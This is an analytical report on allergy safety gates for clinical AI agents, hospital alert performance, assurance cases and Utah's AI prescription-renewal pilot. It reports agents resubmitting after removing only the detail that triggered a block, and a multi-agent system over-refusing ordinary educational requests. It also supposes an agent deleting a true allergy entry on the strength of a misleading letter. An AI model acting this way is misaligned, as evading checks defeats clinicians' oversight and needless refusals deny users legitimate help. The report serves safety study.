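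The rules achieved so little because they mostly check where a statement comes from, not whether it is true. A letter can be genuine, current and about the right patient but still name the wrong lung. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that had one, and they did so equally often whether or not the run contained a serious error. Of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these runs, 58% cited that document.

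Eminovic and colleagues repeated the third arrangement for two of the agents with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but serious errors did not fall further. They suggest that the remaining errors looked well supported by the documents. However, they ran this comparison only once for each agent.

For an allergy gate, these results point to a risk in the allergy list it depends on rather than in the rule, which code can state completely. If an agent can edit the list, a transfer letter with the phrase "no known allergies" could lead the agent to remove a penicillin entry and cite a genuine source for the change. The gate would then apply its rule correctly but allow penicillin for an allergic patient, because the list was wrong.

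In the study, the safeguards also blocked many correct actions. Of the 196 actions that the rules alone blocked, 125 were correct. Half of these unnecessary blocks came from one fail-safe rule, which rejected any claim about a status that had no defined check. With the model checker added, 404 of 595 blocks were unnecessary. Blocking did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed successfully, because they could revise and resubmit. In one run, however, the safeguards wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the summary never reached the record.

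Resubmission also lets some errors through. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs in which the safeguards had correctly blocked something. Some agents removed only the detail that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. An allergy gate is less vulnerable to this, because an order for co-amoxiclav still contains amoxicillin if the agent renames it Augmentin.

### When a gate covers too much

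A hospital might want the gate to check everything the model writes, not just orders. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tried a similar gate in a system of seven cooperating agents. The gate checks for dangerous combinations of a drug and a patient's condition, such as loperamide for diarrhoea with a fever. When it finds one, it refuses the task or adds a warning, for example to a patient leaflet.

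Cruz and Rey-Blanco first applied the gate only to writing tasks. When they extended it to every type of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks marked against physicians' criteria. The system had begun to refuse requests for help countering medical misinformation and educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. They fixed this by limiting the gate to output that tells someone what to take or do, such as translated prescriptions and discharge handouts.

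The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the sample was only 50 tasks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also describe the model as over-refusing, which suggests that it applied at least part of this gate itself. A coded gate that checks only structured orders would not have this problem, since a lecture on co-amoxiclav never becomes an order, but it would leave everything else the model writes unchecked.

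### Errors that the gate cannot see

**A patient may mention an allergy only in conversation.** Suppose a patient tells the hospital's assistant that Augmentin once gave her hives, and nobody updates her record. The next day a doctor orders co-amoxiclav, which is the same drug. The gate checks her recorded allergies, finds no conflict and releases the order. The drug could kill her, but releasing it satisfies the requirement, which covers only recorded allergies.

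The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the model add provisional allergy entries, which the gate treats as real until a clinician reviews them. The model should not be able to delete entries, because a wrong deletion can lead the gate to release a penicillin to an allergic patient, while a wrong addition causes an unnecessary warning. The hospital should test how often the model notices an allergy mentioned in conversation.

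**The software may misread the drug's name.** The Bangladeshi app accepts its reading of a handwritten name automatically if its confidence is at least 0.995, asks the doctor "Is this X?" if its confidence is between 0.9 and 0.995, and otherwise leaves the line for a manual check. On 89 lines from real prescriptions with brand names in its dictionary, it accepted 34 automatically and got 2 of them wrong. In one case it read Napa, a paracetamol syrup, as a morphine product.

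Asking the doctor doesn't catch every mistake. A developer playing the doctor confirmed "Relaxo" for a line that said "Rolac". Relaxo is a brand of the muscle relaxant dantrolene, while Rolac is a brand of the painkiller ketorolac. If the patient had been allergic to ketorolac, the app would have searched the recorded reactions for dantrolene and found nothing.

The app follows the fail-safe principle. It shows "Good to go" only if no check raises a warning, every line is resolved and no question is unanswered. In the final session, this happened for 2 of 30 prescriptions. But the app can't check a line that both its detector and the doctor overlook. The detector missed 39% of lines in a test, and the developer had to mark 33 by hand during the session. The developers built the lookup of past reactions but didn't test it in these sessions.

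The danger in Bangladesh is that the app checks its own reading of the prescription while the pharmacist works from the paper. A structured order removes this difference because the gate and the pharmacy use the same drug code. If the spoken order is for doxycycline but the model enters the code for co-amoxiclav, the gate checks co-amoxiclav and stops the order if the patient is allergic to it. An auditor should therefore confirm that the pharmacy dispenses from the order the gate released, not from a printout or a note beside it.

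**Some advice never becomes an order, so the gate never checks it.** *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* acknowledges that a model can still write a misleading summary even when it can't operate any device. An assistant might tell a patient at home who is allergic to penicillin that co-amoxiclav is the usual treatment for her infection, and she might have some left over. If a doctor followed the same advice, the gate would check the order unless the doctor wrote it on paper. The hospital could screen the assistant's text with a word list or a second model, but either would miss some unsafe advice. Limiting the assistant to staff who must order through the gate would remove most of this risk without screening the text.

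## How coded allergy checks perform in hospitals

A gate outside the model runs the kind of coded allergy check that hospitals have used for years, so their experience shows how much protection the gate gives. Hospitals should compare a learned check with coded checks as they perform in practice, not with a perfect check. Hospital software warns about almost every serious allergy conflict in tests, but doctors override most of the warnings in daily use.

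### Fictional patients in a live system

The longest series of results comes from the Leapfrog Group's yearly survey of US hospitals. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe how a hospital takes the test:

1. Staff enter fictional patients, with their diagnoses and laboratory results, into the same system that holds the hospital's real patients.
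2. A clinician orders drugs for them. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient suffered harm or died.
3. The clinician records whether the software shows a warning, blocks the order or does nothing.
4. The hospital's score is the share of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block. Drugs that the hospital doesn't prescribe are left out.

The test also includes harmless control orders, which should produce no warning, like the doxycycline order in the co-amoxiclav test. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on control orders or take longer than six hours to finish the test, but this affects fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. The 2025 version adds a category of low-priority drug combinations that should not interrupt the doctor, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025).

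Patients seem to be safer in hospitals with higher scores. In an earlier study that Classen and colleagues cite, hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five additional points on the overall score. However, hospitals report their own results, and the test records only whether a warning appears, not whether a doctor would act on it.

The current standard for hospitals, set out in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), falls far short of requiring them to catch every error. To meet it, a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through a system that checks them, and the system must warn about at least 60% of common serious errors. Up to 15% of orders can therefore bypass the software.

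### High averages and a hospital that scored zero

Classen and colleagues analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score for drug-allergy orders rose from 92.9% in 2009 to 98.4% in 2018, and was the highest of any category every year. The overall score rose only from 53.9% to 65.6%. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so hospitals nationwide probably did worse on average.

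The 1.6 points missing from the average score could come from a few hospitals with no working allergy check or from occasional misses at many. If 1.6% of hospitals had scored zero and the rest 100%, the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average) would have been 12.5 points, but it was 7.2. A spread of 7.2 points would roughly fit one hospital in 20 missing a third of its allergy orders and the rest missing none.

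Later publications add little. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 98.1% for allergies at 112 hospitals, but the tests date from 2017 and 2018. The Leapfrog Group then dropped the allergy category because hospitals had done well in it for years (*Summary of Changes to the 2023 Leapfrog Hospital Survey*, 2023), so a hospital could now pass with its allergy check switched off.

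Some results had always been very poor, though the averages did not show it. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on. It compared the database's scores with those of hospitals that used it in 2018.

| Type of error | Medi-Span with every alert on | Hospital average | Range across hospitals |
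|---|---|---|---|
| Drug conflicts with an allergy | 100% | 96.6% | 0–100% |
| Two drugs interact | 100% | 78.0% | 0–100% |
| Drug unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% | 0–100% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% | 0–100% |

At least one hospital got no warning for any of its allergy orders. Co and colleagues conclude that some hospitals had switched off certain types of alert or had alerts that didn't work as designed. Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in attributing failures to hospitals' settings, but a complete absence of warnings at a hospital is hard to explain any other way.

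Those settings are easy to inspect. For example, hospitals can choose whether Medi-Span warns only about the recorded drug, about its whole class, or also about classes that may cross-react. With the narrowest setting, a patient recorded as allergic to ampicillin could receive co-amoxiclav, which also contains a penicillin, without a warning. An auditor can find this setting by reading one line of the configuration.

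A learned check could match the hospitals' average fairly easily. If it stopped all of 186 conflicting orders like Leapfrog's, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 1.6%. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI tools in a similar way at least once a year, because local data can change how such tools perform. A stronger argument for coded checks than their average performance is that people can find out why they failed and correct them.

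### Warnings that silently stop

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine cases of faulty alerts. None concerned an allergy check, but most came from lists of drugs, which allergy checks also depend on. The usual mistake was to ignore the route by which a patient takes the drug.

One alert reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who weren't already taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, which then came only as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it automatically joined the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes. At several organisations, timolol eye drops similarly suppressed a reminder to give heart patients a beta-blocker, because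 timolol is one.

Missing alerts are hard to discover because people don't complain about a warning that doesn't appear. One of the researchers found the varenicline fault only because a Facebook advertisement for the spray prompted him to check his organisation's lists. Needless alerts were easier to find because doctors left comments when they overrode them, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

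The varenicline fault was found by other means, but the readable rule made it easy to confirm and correct. The researcher could look up varenicline in the list, and correcting the list restored the alert for every affected patient. Wright and colleagues also recommend a query that finds all lists containing both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and one that acts only locally. For an allergy check, the equivalent query would find products with no ingredients in the table. A network's weights can't be queried this way. If a learned check missed a new brand of co-amoxiclav, the auditor would have to test other brands one by one, and repeat the tests after retraining.

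Alert statistics can also point to faults. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) ranked about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic by how often staff overrode them, and looked for sudden changes. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them, which warns that a patient's isolation precautions don't match the infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, and the alert did not suit the new practice.

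Al Wahsh and colleagues left out drug-allergy warnings. If the method were applied to these warnings, it could detect that somebody had switched off the check, because the number of warnings would drop to zero. It would miss a brand that had never triggered a warning.

### A rule that doctors usually override

Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analyzed more than 150,000 allergy warnings at one US health system in *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*. They found that clinicians overrode 81% of warnings for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find override rates above 90%.

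Inaccurate allergy records explain much of this. About 10% of hospital patients have a penicillin allergy on record, but fewer than 1% have one that formal testing confirms, according to Elkhalifa and colleagues. Many entries are based on a childhood rash or an upset stomach that nobody investigated.

The checks also flag drugs related to the one on a patient's allergy list. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy warnings that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. In only 9.7% of them was the ordered drug the one on the allergy list. In 65.8% it was another drug of the same class, and in the rest it belonged to a group that might cross-react. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the warnings.

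More than half of these warnings concerned opioids, which commonly cause itching and nausea even without an allergy. Masud and colleagues had previously studied the hospital's 2019 warnings for patients with recorded opioid allergies. Of all the hospital's allergy warnings, 46.4% were for an opioid that was unlikely to cross-react with the one in the patient's allergy record, or that the patient had already received.

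A high override rate can therefore be medically reasonable, but it doesn't show that doctors considered each warning, since they would be right most of the time even if they overrode every warning unread. In Birmingham, doctors overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they expect false warnings and often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. They cited incorrect allergy information as the reason for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, although wrong entries are common.

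Because the requirement allows logged overrides, a hospital can apply the rule to every order and still release nearly all the orders the rule stops. The warning gives the doctor a chance to catch a dangerous order, but a patient with a real penicillin allergy is safe only if the doctor recognizes that this warning matters.

Removing the override button would cause other harm. If a hospital blocked every penicillin for every patient with a recorded allergy, most of those patients would lose a drug they could safely take. Elkhalifa and colleagues link substitute antibiotics to more bowel infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, more infections after surgery and longer hospital stays. The Leapfrog Group advises hospitals to reserve blocks without an override for the few orders that are never justified.

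Correcting the allergy list would reduce both dangers, but prompting staff isn't enough to get it corrected. At the Mayo Clinic, an alert prompted staff to verify allergies that nobody had reviewed during the admission, and they dismissed it 98% of the time. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that the alert could appear when a doctor opened the allergy section before the nurse or pharmacist had finished the review.

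### Letting a model silence warnings

Ordinary code could remove many needless warnings. In Birmingham, 70% of the warnings concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of all warnings on this basis. The lower figure is safer to rely on because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy entry was made. For the others, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. A later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, so the code should also check for a reaction afterwards. A hospital that adopted this exception would have to write it into the requirement, and an auditor could then read it in the code.

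Learned models can use information that coded checks can't, including descriptions of past reactions in doctors' notes. HELIOT, a prototype that Elkhalifa and colleagues describe, combines these descriptions with data on ingredients and on drugs the patient has tolerated. In a test on synthetic patients, it had better precision and recall than conventional rule-based alerts. That test can't show how many real allergies HELIOT would miss, or whether doctors would pay more attention to the warnings that remained.

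Another network that Elkhalifa and colleagues discuss gives an idea of the trade-off. It estimates whether a patient is truly allergic to penicillins and related antibiotics. It recognised 89.5% of the real allergies and correctly cleared 86.1% of the other patients. Suppose a hospital used it to suppress warnings, and one warning in ten concerned a real allergy:

| Out of 1,000 warnings | Still shown | Suppressed |
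|---|---|---|
| 100 for a real allergy | About 90 | About 10 |
| 900 for no real allergy | 125 | 775 |

Doctors would see 215 warnings instead of 1,000, and 42% of them would be real instead of 10%. Let q be the share of real warnings that doctors act on now, and r the share they would act on afterwards. The network prevents more harm than it causes only if

0.895r > q

If doctors now act on half of the real warnings, they would have to act on at least 56% of them after the change. That seems achievable when a warning is four times as likely to be real, but a hospital would have to measure how often doctors act on real warnings. It would also have to test the network on its own patients, because such models have often performed much worse in another country or on another vendor's record system.

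The original requirement covers every recorded allergy, real or not, so an auditor can't accept this trade. All of the roughly 785 suppressed warnings would violate the requirement if the orders went through. The hospital could rewrite it to exempt patients who aren't truly allergic, but the network would then have to identify those patients, and the auditor would again have to estimate a miss rate.

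A model can help without this power by adding details to the warning, such as a mild rash at age five described in a letter. A wrong summary could still mislead the doctor, but the software would stop the order and log any override.

If the hospital wants fewer warnings, it can list in code the warnings that the model may never suppress. Protecting only exact matches would not be enough. Under the Birmingham hospital's definitions, co-amoxiclav prescribed to a patient with a "penicillin" entry would probably count as a match by class, so the model could suppress a warning the patient needs. The list should include warnings about any penicillin for these patients, and warnings based on any entry that records a life-threatening reaction. The model could still suppress many of the opioid warnings about itching and nausea.

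## Making the case for approval

Before a hospital puts an allergy check into use, someone has to decide whether the evidence on coverage, correctness and change control, taken together, is good enough. That evidence is usually presented in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case starts from one broad claim, such as "no conflicting order goes through at this hospital without a logged override", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Health-service standards in England already require a version of this, called a clinical safety case, for health software.

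### From a hazard to a deployed model

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such a case around a learned model. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages. Developers first have to set safety requirements for the whole system. For a learned allergy checker, the stages could then run as follows:

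1. **Scope.** The hazard is that an allergic patient receives a conflicting drug. The developers state how much of the job of preventing this falls to the model and how much to the software and people around it.
2. **Requirements on the model.** They turn the hazard into something measurable, for example that the model misses at most one conflicting order in 100,000, whatever the patient's age and whichever name the order uses for the drug.
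3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. An allergy checker would need enough combination products, brand names and older patients.
4. **Training.** They train candidate models, choose one and justify the choice against the requirements.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen model on separate data or verify it formally. Every requirement needs at least one of the two.
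6. **Deployment.** They show that the model still meets its requirements inside the hospital's software, including when an input is missing.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the argument, and the completed templates make up the safety case.

AMLAS would expose the tiny network's age fault only if somebody wrote "whatever the patient's age" into the requirements, because the developers would then have to test or prove that property.

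The scope can matter more than the rest of the case. If a coded gate sits between the model and the pharmacy, the model no longer has to prevent the hazard, so the developers can set a much weaker requirement for it.

Laher and colleagues held workshops with two companies to compare AMLAS with existing practice. One company's network acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both companies tested their models on separate data, but neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. They mostly treated good scores as evidence of safety.

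The second company required an "area under the curve" above 0.80, which wouldn't be enough for an allergy checker. This score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will need care than to one who won't. An allergy checker could reach 0.80 and still rank a conflicting order below a harmless one in a fifth of pairs. The company also required no missed cases among extreme events such as deaths, which is closer to the allergy rule.

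### The same claim, argued twice

The table sketches the case for the allergy rule in two versions, one where a model does the check and one where a coded gate does it. "Proof" includes reading all of the code, if it is short enough for an auditor to follow every path.

| Claim | Model as the check | Coded gate |
|---|---|---|
| Every order reaches the check | Judgement: the auditor's list of connections to the pharmacy is complete | Judgement: the same |
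| The limit on misses is strict enough | Judgement: the hospital can tolerate one miss in 100,000 conflicts | Not needed: the rule allows none |
| The check gives the right answer | Statistics: about 300,000 conflicting test orders without a miss | Proof: the code stops every order whose listed ingredients include a forbidden one |
| The facts behind that evidence are right | Judgement: the test orders resemble the hospital's, and the answer key is correct | Statistics and judgement: checks of the product table, and clinicians' decisions about which drugs cross-react |
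| A "stop" answer stops the order | Proof: a reading of the code around the model | Proof: a reading of the gate |
| Nobody can change the check unnoticed | Judgement: access controls work and somebody reads the change log | Judgement: the same |
| The evidence survives an update | Statistics: new tests after every retraining | Proof: a new reading if the code changes, and new checks if the tables do |

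Neither case consists entirely of proof, and the weakest claim limits how much an assessor gains from further work on the others. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the test orders differ from the hospital's in a way that matters. A clean test record at 95% confidence leaves roughly another 5% of doubt, so the total is up to about 15%. A confidence level isn't strictly the probability that a claim is true, but the sum is good enough for deciding where to work next. More tests of the same kind would reduce the 5% but leave the 10% unchanged.

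Most of the doubt about the gate concerns the tables. The hospital can reduce this doubt by having a program compare every row of the product table with another supplier's and send each disagreement to a pharmacist. Doubt would remain about the rows that both suppliers get wrong and about the clinical decisions on cross-reacting drugs.

### A case written to justify a decision

People usually write an assurance case to get approval, so they may look only for evidence in favour. The standard example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for about 30 years, and had missed the main dangers. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should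 try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to succeed even when it isn't.

A hospital that has already bought a learned allergy checker would face the same pressure. One of the companies in Laher and colleagues' review said its engineers want to deploy models and might see safety work as a distraction from their main job. If engineers write the case last, they will probably assemble it from whatever results they already have.

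Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a test report or a completed checklist can also justify a decision already made, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. For example, a critic could challenge the claim that the test patients resemble the hospital's patients by asking for the ages of both groups.

This reply is sound if someone tries to refute the case for approval. The hospital can set the claims and the pass marks before anyone sees results, and record what finding would defeat each claim. It can then pay a reviewer who gains nothing from approval to look for such findings. These steps help only if the reviewer can stop or delay the launch.

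### What medical assessors ask for

In the United States, an allergy check may not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. FDA guidance has listed drug-allergy warnings as an example of exempt software. The agency relaxed parts of this guidance in January 2026, but the requirement that professionals be able to review the basis for the advice is in the law itself.

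A coded check easily meets that condition by displaying "contains amoxicillin; patient allergic to penicillin". A network that answers only "stop" doesn't meet it, and one that releases orders without involving a professional gives no advice at all. A learned check is therefore more likely than a coded one to count as a device.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI that counts as a device to describe the model, show where the data came from and whom they represent, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor the device in use. Under separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in its application, with an assessment of the risks and how it will test each change, and then make them without applying again. For an allergy checker, the plan might allow retraining on new brands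 if the new version stops every conflicting order in a fixed test set. The manufacturer would not need to apply again after retraining, but an auditor would still have to restart the count of clean cases from zero.

In the European Union, companies called notified bodies assess most medical software that carries more than minimal risk. Their questionnaire, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), covers a manufacturer's processes and explicitly sets no specific requirements for products. Several of its questions would be awkward for the maker of a learned allergy checker:

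- Has the manufacturer listed the alternatives to AI and compared their benefit, safety and performance?
- Does the clinical benefit outweigh the additional risks of AI, compared with conventional methods for the same use?
- Does the device use the model's output to control a risk?
- If the model has operating limits, such as a maximum dose, what ensures that it stays within them?

Eight lines of code could replace a learned comparison of ingredients, so the manufacturer would have to show what the network adds. Notified bodies also generally refuse to certify devices that keep learning in use, unless the manufacturer ensures that the devices stay within what it validated.

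The questionnaire will not cover the EU's AI Act until a later revision. The Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the design and training, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices (The National Law Review, July 2026).

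Neither the FDA's AI guidance nor the AI Act requires a link from a requirement to particular weights. In the Act, traceability means logs that let people reconstruct how a system behaved in use. IEC 62304 does require a hazard trace, but a manufacturer can enter the whole network in it as one part of the software. An assessor can therefore approve a learned component even if no one has located the rule inside it, provided the other evidence is strong enough.

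### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, an AI system began renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah. The state had waived the laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals so that Doctronic, a telehealth company, could test the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

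A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing data, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks whether the drug still works and what side effects the patient has noticed. It checks all the patient's medicines and supplements for interactions, and it must "confirm current allergy status and any new sensitivities". Finally, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.

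The AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment. It can renew only about 190 common drugs, a list that excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. An outside adversarial test found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

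The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which describes phase two differently, as a check of 10% of cases. By November the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*.

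In April, members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that they had learned of it only after the fact. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That argument supports a claim about the AI and a doctor together, so it will no longer apply once doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

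Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The only published study of Doctronic's technology, by the company's scientists, measured how often its diagnoses matched doctors' in 500 telehealth consultations. In an assurance case, that study would support a claim about diagnosis but not the claim about renewals.

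The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and they would not tell reporters whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

### What the agreement figures leave out

The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports these figures from the state's data sheet:

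- When the AI recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%.
- When the AI referred a case, the doctor agreed in 69% of cases and found the referral overcautious in 31%.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure could not fall below 91%, because the second doctor saw only the disagreements. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might reject a few. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

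The state had also received risk ratings for the disagreements, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". It had received no reports of serious safety incidents in about the first three months. This early evidence is encouraging for the pilot's general purpose, but it contains almost nothing about allergy conflicts.

**Renewals rarely conflict with an allergy.** The patient is normally already taking the drug, and co-amoxiclav, as a short-course antibiotic, isn't on the list. Conflicts can still arise because the list includes aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen, which cause severe reactions in some people, and lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat even after years of use. If two renewals in 1,000 conflicted with an allergy and the AI missed both, the agreement rate would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even if the first 250 patients had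 each brought one conflicting renewal and the AI had caught them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1.2%.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose an emergency department records a reaction to lisinopril, but the patient doesn't mention it to the AI. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor sees no allergy and approves, and the renewal counts as an agreement in the data sheet.

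The policy memorandum acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but doesn't reliably contain the allergies and adverse reactions in a patient's medical record. The office considered requiring access to that record and decided against it, partly because many patients have no regular doctor whose record the system could retrieve. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

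The memorandum defends this by comparing it with ordinary practice. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from dispensing history alone, and Utah allows up to 30 days' supply or the amount last dispensed. The comparison is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise run out of a drug. But the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors can talk to the patient face to face, and that the missing information matters most in managing long-term disease, which is what the pilot does. The comparison also can show only that the AI does about as well as other channels, whereas the allergy rule requires that no conflicting order go through without an override.

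**The agreement doesn't require anyone to count allergy conflicts.** In phases one and two, it requires doctors to evaluate whether each decision was appropriate, as well as the medication history, the screening for drug interactions and the assessment of symptoms. A doctor could notice an allergy when judging whether a decision was appropriate, but allergies are not listed separately. The monthly reports must include the numbers of accepted and denied requests and the rates of agreement, but not the number of conflicts the AI faced or missed. The agreement also provides for "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process", meaning a log of every decision point. Such a log could show that the AI asked about allergies, but not that it would stop the next conflicting renewal.

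In phase three, sampling would make rare misses harder to find. If ten renewals in 10,000 conflicted with an allergy and doctors reviewed a random 10%, they would have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. If they reviewed 5%, the chance would be 60%. The patients would normally have the drug before anyone checked.

Changes to the system would weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. The state says it is in no hurry for that to happen. An adjustment that reduces needless referrals could also prevent referrals that would have caught an allergy.

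Utah's newer pilots tighten some of these terms. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a second renewal system, from August AI, will start with about 148 drugs, better links to medical records and outside evaluation. HealthDay adds that August AI needs written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

The missing evidence about allergies would not be hard to collect. Evaluators could submit renewals for fictional patients, as the Leapfrog Group does with hospital software, and include both reactions that the patient mentions and reactions that appear only in the medical record. They could report missed allergies separately from the overall agreement rate. Doctronic could also put a coded gate between the AI and the pharmacy, since the drug list and the recorded allergies can both be stored as codes. The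 assurance case would then have to show how often the patient's allergies reach the gate.
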